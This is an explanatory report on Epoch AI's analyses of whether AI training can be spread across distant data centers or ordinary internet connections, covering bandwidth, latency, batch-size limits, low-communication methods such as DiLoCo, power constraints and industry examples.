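# Epoch AI's analyses of whether decentralized training can scale

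## What has Epoch AI asked about decentralized training, and why is distance a problem?

Decentralized training means training one AI model on computers in several places, sometimes thousands of kilometers apart. Developers have usually preferred a single site packed with specialized chips, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence, has been asking since 2024 whether distance rules out decentralized training at large scale. A company that links its own data centers with dedicated fiber could train a model at the largest scales now planned, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025). It is probably also technically possible for many small owners to do this by pooling their computers over the ordinary internet, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training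 over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes that they are unlikely to gather as much computing power this decade as the leading companies use.

The word "decentralized" appears in both titles but refers to two very different setups. The company trains across several large data centers, perhaps a few dozen, and reserves fiber lines between them for the run. A clearer name for this is *multi-site training*. In *internet training*, the computers belong to many people or firms and exchange data over their owners' existing connections. A node is a participant in either kind of run, whether one computer or a whole data center. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center, so a run spread over neighboring buildings on a campus hardly counts as multi-site.

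Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) say in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy discussions often conflate the two arrangements. They propose calling the company's version "distributed" and the community's "decentralised". Their distinction depends on whether a central body coordinates the run, which is a stricter test than who owns the computers. Their example of a decentralised run is INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained on chips on several continents, but they also say that no project had become fully decentralised by mid-2025.

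### One step of training

A language model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for using them to turn text into predictions. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the computer runs the model on a batch of text to predict each next token, measures how wrong the predictions are, and calculates a small correction to each parameter that would have improved them. The full list of corrections is called the gradient. The computer applies it, which makes the model slightly better, and repeats the process with the next batch.

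The simplest way to share this work among nodes is data parallelism:

1. Every node holds a complete copy of the model and takes a share of the batch.
2. Each node computes a gradient from its own share.
3. The nodes send one another their gradients and combine them into one.
4. Every node applies the combined gradient, so that all the copies are identical again.

The result is the same as if a single enormous computer had processed the whole batch. Steps 3 and 4 are the synchronization, which takes longer when the chips are far apart. The next batch needs the updated parameters, so chips that have finished their share sit idle until they arrive. Engineers can shorten the wait by sending the corrections for the model's last layers while the chips are still computing those for the earlier ones.

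The amount of arithmetic in a whole run follows from two numbers, the count of parameters N and the count of training tokens D:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The chips multiply by the parameter and add the product to a running sum, which takes two operations, and working backwards to the gradient takes four more. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and saw 1 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in October 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. A frontier run is one near the largest of its time.

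"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and N in the formula counts only those. The gradient still covers all the parameters, so synchronizing these models takes a lot of network traffic relative to the compute they use.

The Chinchilla rule, from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, is to divide a compute budget so that a model gets about 20 training tokens per parameter. Doubling the parameters therefore doubles the tokens and quadruples the compute. Developers now often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In Epoch's study of linked data centers, Sevilla and Troynikov note that recent open models have used up to 480 tokens per active parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

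The number of synchronizations is the number of tokens divided by the batch size. Bigger batches therefore look like an easy cure for a slow network: make each batch a hundred times larger, and the nodes need to combine gradients only a hundredth as often. The trouble is that a gradient is an estimate from a sample. More text makes the estimate less noisy, and once it is precise enough, further text is mostly wasted. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe this with a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

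ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise / b)

ΔL is the improvement from one update with a batch of b tokens, ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch, and b_noise measures how noisy the gradients are. At a tenth of b_noise, an update achieves 9% of the maximum, and doubling the batch nearly doubles that, to 17%. At b_noise, an update achieves half the maximum, but a batch ten times larger achieves only 91%. The critical batch size is where this curve bends. It rises as the model improves, because it takes more examples to reveal the errors that remain. How fast it rises is unsettled, and Epoch's estimates depend heavily on that rate.

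### Bandwidth and latency

A connection can be slow because it has low bandwidth, meaning it carries few bits per second, or high latency, meaning even a short message takes a long time to arrive.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, requires sending 16 gigabits per update if each entry of the gradient is stored in 16 bits. This takes about 270 seconds at 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI gives as a typical upload speed for a home connection. It takes 0.04 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, the speed of one network port on the servers in Sevilla and Troynikov's study. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model needs 20 billion training tokens, or 20,000 updates with a million tokens per batch. Sending the gradients for the whole run would take 62 days over the home connection and 13 minutes through the faster port.

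Both figures are too low. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that when many nodes combine their gradients, each must receive about two numbers per parameter, one as the nodes sum the gradients and another as they share the total, which roughly doubles the times.

Distance also adds latency. Light in glass fiber takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer, so a 4,000 km line delays every message by at least 20 milliseconds, and ordinary internet routes take longer. If the fast connection has a latency of 100 milliseconds, sending the gradient takes 0.14 seconds instead of 0.04. Ten times the bandwidth would cut this to 0.104 seconds, but even more bandwidth couldn't bring it below 0.1. In an example from Sevilla and Troynikov that combines both limits, a business connection with 10 gigabits per second of bandwidth and 100 milliseconds of latency could deliver the gradient of a model with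 at most 560 million parameters within one second.

A delay of a tenth of a second is tolerable if the nodes synchronize once per batch, but far too slow for tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications among chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper, counts four exchanges per layer for every update. A model with 120 layers would need 480 exchanges, which would take 48 seconds per update at 100 milliseconds each. Inside a cluster, where one exchange takes about 9 microseconds, the total is about 4 milliseconds. This is why proposals for distant data centers mostly keep tensor parallelism inside each site and use data parallelism between sites.

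### Epoch's four analyses

Epoch first considered spreading training across distant sites as a possible way around a power shortage. On 20 August 2024, Epoch co-founder Jaime Sevilla published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* with Tamay Besiroglu, Ben Cottier, Josh You, Edu Roldán, Pablo Villalobos and Ege Erdil. They asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030, given the supply of power, chips and data and the delays within training itself. They concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times the compute used for GPT-4, would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint to limit growth. They expected a single campus to reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by then, while a network of data centers across the United States might reach 2 to 45 gigawatts.

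In a November 2024 paper, Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, an outside collaborator, then estimated how large a three-month training run can get before moving data within and between chips starts to reduce utilization. Utilization here is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training. They found that it begins to fall at around 10²⁸ FLOP and that latency makes runs beyond about 10³¹ FLOP impossible; Epoch's summary gives figures twice as large. These limits apply even to chips in one building, and long cables add to them.

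Much of the gap between the paper and the August report, which called 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible, comes from different assumptions. The August report allows runs of up to nine months. According to Epoch AI's summary, efficiency also holds up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP if batches can grow as quickly as another 2024 paper found. Changing the batch-size assumption can therefore change the estimate by a factor of more than a hundred.

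On 28 October 2025, Sevilla and Anton Troynikov asked whether a company could carry out a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. They concluded that it could, without adding much time or expense, though they expect companies to build single campuses as large as they can before splitting training across sites. They mentioned training over the internet only in a footnote, where they called it unlikely to result in any frontier runs.

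Sevilla returned to that footnote alone on 29 December 2025, asking how far training over the internet can scale. He worries more about whether such projects can assemble enough chips than about bandwidth, since newer methods let nodes communicate far less.

All four analyses are calculations that nobody has tested at full scale. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say an experiment on their question would take millions of chips. The analyses are also slightly dated, and Epoch AI's author page for Jaime Sevilla, as of 2 December 2026, lists nothing newer by him on decentralized training.

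### Why the answer matters

For companies, the issue is electricity. On current trends, training clusters would need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. Sevilla and Troynikov cite John Ketchum, the head of the utility NextEra, who said that some American sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening constraints on American construction. A company that can spread a training run over ten sites needs only one gigawatt at each, which is much easier to find than ten gigawatts at a single site.

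It is less clear how soon anyone will be forced to do this. Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that companies are already turning to several sites because power is short. But single sites are still growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports, in a finding from September 2026, that the record for power capacity in one data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024.

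For governments, the concern is that decentralized training may be harder to detect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists detectability as one of the properties that make AI chips useful for regulating AI. A large installation holds tens of thousands of chips and draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes, so it is hard to hide. A footnote acknowledges that decentralized training might undermine this detectability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the monitoring and enforcement schemes it reviews also depend on detectability, and warns that it could erode within a decade if training keeps spreading out.

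Multi-site training only slightly weakens the premise, because each site is still huge and only a handful of firms can afford the network. It does leave one loophole, "compute structuring", which Kryś and colleagues describe as dividing a run among several cloud providers so that no single provider sees a job large enough to report. Sevilla and Troynikov say that splitting a run over a thousand or more small sites would bring few benefits, except perhaps concealment.

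Training over the internet is harder to oversee, since there may be no large site to inspect and, in the fully decentralized form that some projects aim for, nobody able to switch the run off. Sevilla concludes that rules enforced through large data centers cannot reach models small enough for internet projects to train, so as those projects grow, the smallest model such rules can cover gets larger.

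## Can data centers far apart train one model together?

A company that wants to train one model across distant data centers needs fast links between them and enough electricity to run them all. In its August 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each would allow by 2030 and found that electricity was the tighter limit.

### The 2024 estimate

Epoch first considered latency, using a pessimistic case in which an 11,000 km loop of fiber connects every major data center hub in the United States. Light takes 55 milliseconds to travel around it. The sites synchronize through a "ring all-reduce", in which each site adds its own numbers to pieces of the gradient and passes them to its neighbor. The first lap completes the sums and the second delivers them to every site, so the two laps take 110 milliseconds.

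With one synchronization per update, a 300-day run has time for at most 240 million updates. Epoch assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the largest size OpenAI is rumored to have used for GPT-4. The run could process 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough under the Chinchilla rule for a model with 700 trillion parameters. Training that model would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times as much as the run that Epoch thought feasible by 2030, so latency would not be an obstacle to the 2030 run.

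Bandwidth is a tighter limit. Let N be the number of parameters, T the length of the run in seconds, B the batch size in tokens and F the bandwidth of each link in bits per second. If each entry of the gradient takes 8 bits, two laps take 16N/F seconds, ignoring latency. The run can then process T × B × F / 16N tokens. Setting this equal to the 20N tokens of the Chinchilla rule gives the largest possible run:

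C = 6 × N × 20N = 3/8 × T × B × F

The limit rises in proportion to bandwidth. If each link has one 51.2-terabit switch, which was a standard product in 2024, the limit is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A model trained at that limit would have about 16 trillion parameters, and each synchronization would take five seconds.

However, a company can install many switches on each link. Epoch used Google's B4 network as a precedent for installing 8 to 32, and expected each switch to be 7 to 17 times faster by 2030. It forecast links of 4 to 20 petabits per second (Pbps; a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits), enough for training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

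Epoch projected that the power capacity of American data centers would grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which comes to 8 gigawatts. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch widened this to between 2 and 45 gigawatts, enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Each end of that FLOP range is at most a tenth of the corresponding end of the bandwidth range.

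Bandwidth is also much easier to add than power. The company can put more fibers in the same trench, while a new transmission line typically takes about ten years and a new American power plant waits around five years for a grid connection. The power estimate depends on a guess about how much power one company can get, and Epoch deliberately assumed that nobody would build power plants faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting.

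### A 10-gigawatt design

Sevilla and Troynikov chose the sites for the 10-gigawatt network in Epoch AI's 2025 study by searching federal data for gas plants that stand idle much of the time. They picked 23, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, for a total of 10.0 gigawatts. The largest, at Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year. In two pairs, the plants are only about a kilometer apart, so there are really 21 sites by Epoch's own 10 km rule of thumb. Sevilla and Troynikov doubt that these particular plants could supply that much power, and use them as a proxy for the power available nearby.

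Ten gigawatts would run about 3.7 million of NVIDIA's GB200-generation chips. At 30% utilization, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active per token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. A real developer would use much of its compute for reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, which are easier to spread across data centers, but Epoch treats the whole run as ordinary pretraining to make the test harder.

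The main question is how often the sites have to synchronize. Epoch extrapolates from a 2025 paper by Bergsma and colleagues, in which the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, and arrives at 1.1 billion tokens per batch. The rest is division:

- 2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion per batch = 1.8 million updates
- 100 days / 1.8 million updates = 4.8 seconds per batch

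Epoch wants synchronization to take at most 5% as long as the computation, or roughly a quarter of a second. At 16 bits per entry, the gradient is 1.15 petabits. Here the sites send data both ways around the ring at once, so one lap is enough and each link carries the gradient only once in each direction. Sending it at 6 Pbps takes 190 milliseconds, and the 4,800 km of fiber adds 24 milliseconds of latency, for a total of about 220 milliseconds. Even if every chip sat idle during every synchronization, the run would take less than five extra days.

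Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but it is relatively cheap to build on land. Epoch estimates that the fiber would cost $290 million, mostly for digging, and the switches $120 million. The $410 million total is less than half a percent of the $90 billion it would cost to build the data centers, not counting another $150 billion for chips.

The budget has no separate line for transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals into light and back. At 800 gigabits per channel, each link needs 7,500 of them at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. Even at $10,000 apiece they would cost about $3.5 billion, or 4% of construction, so adding them would not change Epoch's conclusion.

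### Limits inside each data center

Epoch AI assumes that the chips within each site already work together efficiently, and considers only the difficulty added by distance. That is a big assumption for the 10-gigawatt run. In Epoch AI's summary of the data-movement study, efficiency starts to fall at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP even without long-distance links, and this run is two and a half times that size.

Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with 100 times the compute of an earlier one has ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If the batch size and training time stay the same, there are ten times as many updates, and each must do ten times as much arithmetic in a tenth of the time. The developer therefore needs 100 times as many chips, and each chip does a tenth as much work per update. Efficiency falls because each chip multiplies smaller matrices. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about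 2d³ operations but only 3d² transfers to and from memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the transfers only to a quarter, so as d shrinks, the chip eventually spends most of its time waiting for data.

At a much larger scale, adding chips stops helping at all. Epoch calls this the latency wall. The four exchanges per layer that tensor parallelism requires have to fit into the time available for one update:

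4 × n_layer × t_latency ≤ t_train × B / (20 × N)

Here n_layer is the number of layers, t_latency the delay for one exchange and t_train the length of the run. Rearranging gives the largest possible model:

N ≤ t_train × B / (80 × n_layer × t_latency)

Epoch's calculation uses three months, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds, and gives about 400 trillion parameters, which corresponds to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Larger models would have more layers but could also use larger batches, and Epoch expects these effects to roughly cancel out.

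*Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) presents an online tool, released with the study, that lets anyone vary these assumptions. In its demonstration, 16 million gaming chips from 2012, costing about $5 billion, could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, five times GPT-4's compute, in three months. By default, the simulator covers connections within and between machines, but users can add a third level for links between data centers. That would be a natural way to test the 10-gigawatt design, which Sevilla and Troynikov worked out in a spreadsheet.

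### How much depends on batch size

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different batch sizes. Shortly before the data-movement paper came out, Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47, close to the square root that Sevilla and Troynikov later used. Epoch AI calculates that with that growth rate, training stays efficient up to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than the 10-gigawatt run.

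But if batches can't grow that fast, the chips inside each site lose efficiency and the distant sites have to synchronize too often. The table shows how the 10-gigawatt run would fare with the batch sizes from Epoch's calculations, and with the batch of 276 million tokens that Zhang and colleagues' formula gives for a dataset this large. The delays are calculated as if no communication overlapped with computation.

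| Tokens per batch | Used in | Time per batch | Delay at 6 Pbps | Delay with unlimited bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | Latency-wall example | 0.02 s | 1,250 days | 139 days |
| 60 million | 2024 report | 0.26 s | 83 days | 9 days |
| 276 million | Zhang and colleagues' formula | 1.2 s | 18 days | 2 days |
| 1.1 billion | 2025 design | 4.8 s | 4.5 days | 0.5 days |

The design still looks workable with Zhang and colleagues' batches, since the company could buy about five times as much bandwidth. With batches of 60 million tokens, it would have to do most of the communication at the same time as computation. The largest batch that Epoch AI cites from an actual run is DeepSeek-V3's, at 63 million tokens, so the design relies on batches 17 times larger.

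### One campus or many?

Epoch still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get one. Every long-distance link is another thing that can fail, and engineers have to make scheduling and saving the model's state work across sites. Each location has its own permits and shortages of skilled labor, and fiber that crosses state lines needs permits too. A single campus is also more flexible, because it can run any training method designed for scattered sites as well as new methods that need much more communication than scattered sites can support.

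The main argument for spreading data centers out is the limited capacity of the power grid. Sevilla and Troynikov cite a 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, which found that the existing American grid could support 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they agree to cut their consumption for the equivalent of 22 hours a year. That capacity is scattered over many places, and even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities also worry that an AI company might go bankrupt after they have built expensive infrastructure for it, and they could find new customers more easily for several small sites than for one enormous one. Smaller sites also get through the grid connection queue faster.

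Epoch predicts that clusters of up to about a gigawatt will occupy single sites, and that those above 10 gigawatts will be spread across networks of sites. It is vaguer about the range in between, though it suggests in the article's introduction that multi-gigawatt campuses will come first.

### What companies have built

Companies were already training models across neighboring sites when Epoch wrote. Google trained Gemini Ultra in several data centers, and according to the notes in *Multicluster training*, it kept a full copy of the model on each group of 4,096 chips and used data parallelism between groups. According to the same notes, OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI guesses that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four buildings close together, drawing 20 to 200 megawatts in total.

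Meta has published the most detail. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that the company has run training jobs on about 100,000 chips in several buildings since Llama 4, with data parallelism between buildings, much as in Epoch's design. But the distances are short, since 99% of messages between buildings arrive within 85 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 17 km in fiber. Meta now plans to train across regions that may be more than 200 km apart, and gives power as the reason. The paper also reports that for mixture-of-experts models with many experts, the gradients get so large that it can be better to place different layers in different buildings and send intermediate results between them. This complicates Epoch's design, which is for a very large mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters.

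The best public evidence for long distances is a test by NVIDIA, which trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips split between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. Training ran at more than 96% of the speed of the same number of chips in one place. The measured round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, twice as long as light needs to travel there and back through fiber. If actual latency in Epoch's 10-gigawatt design is also twice what Epoch assumes, synchronization would take about 240 milliseconds, right at the 5% limit. The test is encouraging, but Epoch's design has 1,200 times as many chips.

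Microsoft has gone furthest in building for long distances. Its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and a dedicated fiber network connects them. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company had to spread the work out because of land and power. In it, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says that training will have to span several regions.

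It is less clear that Microsoft has trained a frontier model this way. Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site had no working AI capacity when Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, and that the first chips were there by April 2026. Neither that announcement nor Microsoft's more technical *Infinite scale* (2025) names a model trained at both sites. Microsoft trained its own MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 chips at one site, according to the notes in *MAI-1*.

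The network may also need to grow. Microsoft put its network's capacity in 2025 at up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of what Epoch calls for on each link. If all of that capacity were available between two sites, sending the gradient of a 2-trillion-parameter model would take 80 milliseconds, which is fast enough. The gradient of the 72-trillion-parameter model that Epoch considers would take almost three seconds.

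Smaller providers have started selling similar connections over shorter distances. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that joins two data centers 83 km apart and presents them to customers as one cluster.

Single campuses have kept growing, as Epoch expected. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site has 824. With Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and other overhead, New Carlisle can draw about 1.2 gigawatts, an eighth of the power of the 2025 design.

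Google's computing power is more spread out. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2026 Google's three sites around Columbus, Ohio together had the computing power of about 520,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, compared with 760,000 for the largest single site at the time. The estimates don't show whether Google trains one model across all three.

Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest campus in Epoch's ranking of planned sites, is planned to have 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment in 2028. That is less than a third of what the 10-gigawatt design requires, so a company that wanted to train at that scale in 2028 would have to link several campuses.

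## Can ordinary internet connections carry a large training run?

Without dedicated fiber between the nodes, sending a full gradient after every batch is hopeless for a large model. Epoch AI illustrates this with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million. Suppose the nodes had trained it by plain data parallelism over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second:

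- 14.8 trillion tokens / 63 million per batch = 235,000 updates
- 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits / 60 megabits per second = 8.3 days per update
- 235,000 updates × 8.3 days = 5,300 years

Epoch rounds this to 5,000 years. The factor of 2 accounts for sending a gradient and receiving the combined one. The total includes only communication time and assumes every node can hold the whole model.

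Yet several groups have trained models with billions of parameters over the internet by changing the training procedure so that the nodes send less data, less often.

### Sending less data, less often

The most important of these methods is DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each round has five steps:

1. Every node starts with the same model.
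2. Each node trains its own copy on its own data for H ordinary steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each node works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The nodes average these changes and treat the result as a gradient for a single outer step on the shared model. The outer step uses momentum, which means that it keeps some of the direction of earlier outer steps.
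5. Every node replaces its copy with the updated shared model.

This cuts traffic by a factor of H. According to Epoch AI, the DiLoCo researchers could use up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss in quality, which would cut the 5,300 years to 11. Quality falls because the copies drift apart between synchronizations, so the result no longer matches that of plain data parallelism.

Quantization makes each message smaller by rounding the entries to fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits per entry, and a later version of DiLoCo used 4, which makes messages four and eight times smaller than at 32 bits. Epoch gives the reduction from 32 bits as two- to fourfold, but those figures are correct only for a reduction from 16 bits. Using 4 bits would cut the 11 years to 16 months. Some researchers have tried a single bit, though nobody has shown that this works at scale.

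Nodes can also leave out most of the entries, which is called sparsification, and send only some, such as the largest or a random selection. Discarding the rest would lose information, so each node usually stores what it left out and adds it to the next round's changes, a technique called error feedback. Small corrections to a parameter then add up over several rounds until the node sends them. Error feedback uses some memory, and the corrections arrive late. Sending a quarter of the entries would cut the 16 months to four, ignoring the extra bits needed to identify those entries.

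Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them at different times, which spreads communication across each round instead of concentrating it at the end. The nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it a few steps later, which barely affects quality if the delay is short. However, this overlap can hide communication time only while the nodes have computation to do.

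That limit matters for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) assume that each training step for such a model takes 20 seconds of computing, or 54 days for 235,000 steps. Communication would take longer than that, so the run would last four months, which is still far less than 5,000 years. In their simulation, which uses 300 inner steps and less compression, the nodes would need 1.7 gigabits per second to spend half their time computing. That is 28 times Epoch's figure for home upload speed, but some businesses have connections that fast.

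### Splitting the model, or only generating text

All of these methods require every node to hold a full copy of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 1.3 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold, and training needs working memory on top of that.

The alternative is to give each node a few of the model's layers. A node processes some text, passes its intermediate results (the activations) to a node with the next layers, and later receives gradients back along the same route. SWARM, a 2023 system by Ryabinin and colleagues, assigns several nodes to each group of layers so that it can route work around a node that is slow or has left. Its designers point out that computation grows with the square of a model's width, while communication grows only in proportion to the width. Nodes therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting when they train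 larger models.

*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) reports that methods of this kind have trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters over connections of 200 megabits per second, at about half the normal speed. Protocol Models, a method from Long's company Pluralis Research, restricts the activations to a small set of directions shared by all the nodes, so a node can represent them with up to 100 times fewer numbers. Pluralis used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The drawbacks are that the method limits what the layers can pass to one another and requires spare copies in case nodes leave.

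Reinforcement learning is easier to decentralize. When developers use it to train reasoning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the chip time, and the nodes doing it only have to send back text. They need fresh copies of the model, but in asynchronous reinforcement learning they can keep generating with a copy that is two to five updates old while the new one downloads.

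For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had more than 800 nodes generate attempts for an existing model with 32 billion parameters. These nodes used four times as much compute as those updating the model, partly because the project threw away groups of attempts that gave no training signal. Attempts generated by old copies of the model also create extra work, since the trainer has to run them through the current model again. Someone still has to pretrain the starting model. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

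### Unreliable computers and strangers

Computers on the internet differ in speed and may disconnect without warning, and their owners may cheat. Epoch AI considers these problems less serious than bandwidth because it thinks clever engineering can solve them. It cites two systems, SWARM and Tasklets, as support. Both deal with mixed and unreliable hardware, and Epoch gives no separate argument about cheating.

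Epoch AI's confidence about hardware looks justified. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which no node waits for another. A central program collects updates from whichever nodes are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to nodes that have processed more text. If a node fails, the others keep training, and the failed node receives the current model when it returns.

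The Google team simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight groups, the system spent 88% of the cluster's time on useful training, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can drop broken machines and continue. A model with 5 billion parameters scored about the same on benchmarks with either method.

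In a test that mixed two generations of Google's chips, waiting for all eight groups kept the hardware busy only 84% of the time. Never waiting raised this to 100% but cut the average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 25.7. With a short grace period, the hardware stayed busy 100% of the time and the score was 37.0.

Google owned all those chips, so these results don't show whether a training run can withstand cheating. The best evidence on that comes from Covenant-72B, a model that Covenant AI trained by paying anonymous participants through a blockchain. A validator checks whether a sample of the submitted updates make the model better at predicting text. It also compares the improvement on each sampled participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data, which helps catch people who copy someone else's update. Before merging the updates, the system rescales them so that none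 can dominate.

This worked well enough to produce a usable model, though it wasted some effort. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round and the system used 16.9, leaving out about three in ten. Some of those were spares because Covenant AI deliberately kept more participants active than it needed. The run doesn't show how well the checks would work against a well-funded attacker who wanted to damage the model rather than collect payments.

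### What more nodes cost

DiLoCo works less well as the number of nodes grows. Epoch AI estimates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need 6 times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

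The published results allow a rough check. In the experiments, doubling a model's parameters, which quadruples its compute under the Chinchilla rule, lowered the loss (the error in predicting text) by about 6%. For a model with 90 million parameters, the extra loss from using eight nodes was equivalent to halving the compute. For one with 2.4 billion parameters, it was equivalent to dividing the compute by only 1.35. If the penalty stays at that level, using 10,000 nodes would reduce effective compute by a factor of about 4, but the formula that Charles and colleagues fit to all their DiLoCo results gives a factor of 9.

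So Epoch's 6 is a reasonable middle value, but 10,000 nodes is 1,250 times the study's maximum of eight. The study used at most four nodes for its largest models, which had 10 billion parameters. At that size, two nodes slightly outperformed ordinary data parallelism, and four did slightly worse.

So many nodes can also do only a limited amount of useful work at once. In the same study, the best total batch size grew with roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. If that trend held to 10,000 nodes, the batch would be only 23 times as large as for one node, so each node would get about 1/440 as much text per step. Each node would finish its inner steps sooner but still have to send just as much data.

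Both problems depend on the number of separate copies of the model, not the number of chips. A project could reduce these problems by recruiting a few dozen small data centers instead of thousands of individuals, but it would be less open.

### From INTELLECT-1 to a frontier run

Epoch AI's case that bandwidth won't stop much larger runs starts from INTELLECT-1, which took 6 × 10²² FLOP. Its nodes computed for about 38 minutes, or 100 inner steps, and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing at 8 bits per entry. (Covenant AI gives the average as 8.3 minutes.) Epoch then adds two improvements:

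- Using 4 bits and sending a quarter of the entries shrinks each message eightfold. The model can then be 8 times larger for the same traffic, and under the Chinchilla rule its training takes 64 times as much compute.
- Streaming hides the communication behind the 38 minutes of computing. This allows a model twice as large again, and 4 times the compute.

Multiplying these gives 6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 = 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little less than GPT-4's training compute and about a thirtieth of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

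Even this estimate is probably too high. A larger model needs a faster cluster, which leaves less computing time between synchronizations to overlap with communication. Epoch accounts for this when calculating the gain from streaming, but not the gain from compression. By Epoch's formula, a model 8 times larger would have only 9 minutes of computing per round instead of 38, and communication would already fill 7 of those 9 minutes. Applying the correction to both improvements gives a model 9 times larger instead of 16, and a run of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of Grok 4's.

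Reaching frontier scale would therefore require going well beyond these two steps. By the same formula, a run as large as Grok 4's would need about 400 times less traffic than INTELLECT-1 for a given model size, connections faster by the same factor, or some combination of the two. That doesn't seem out of reach. Increasing the inner steps from 100 to 500 would provide a factor of 5, and using small data centers' connections instead of home connections could provide more than 10. Stronger compression would have to provide the rest. But the losses in quality would accumulate, and nobody has combined all of these methods at close to that scale.

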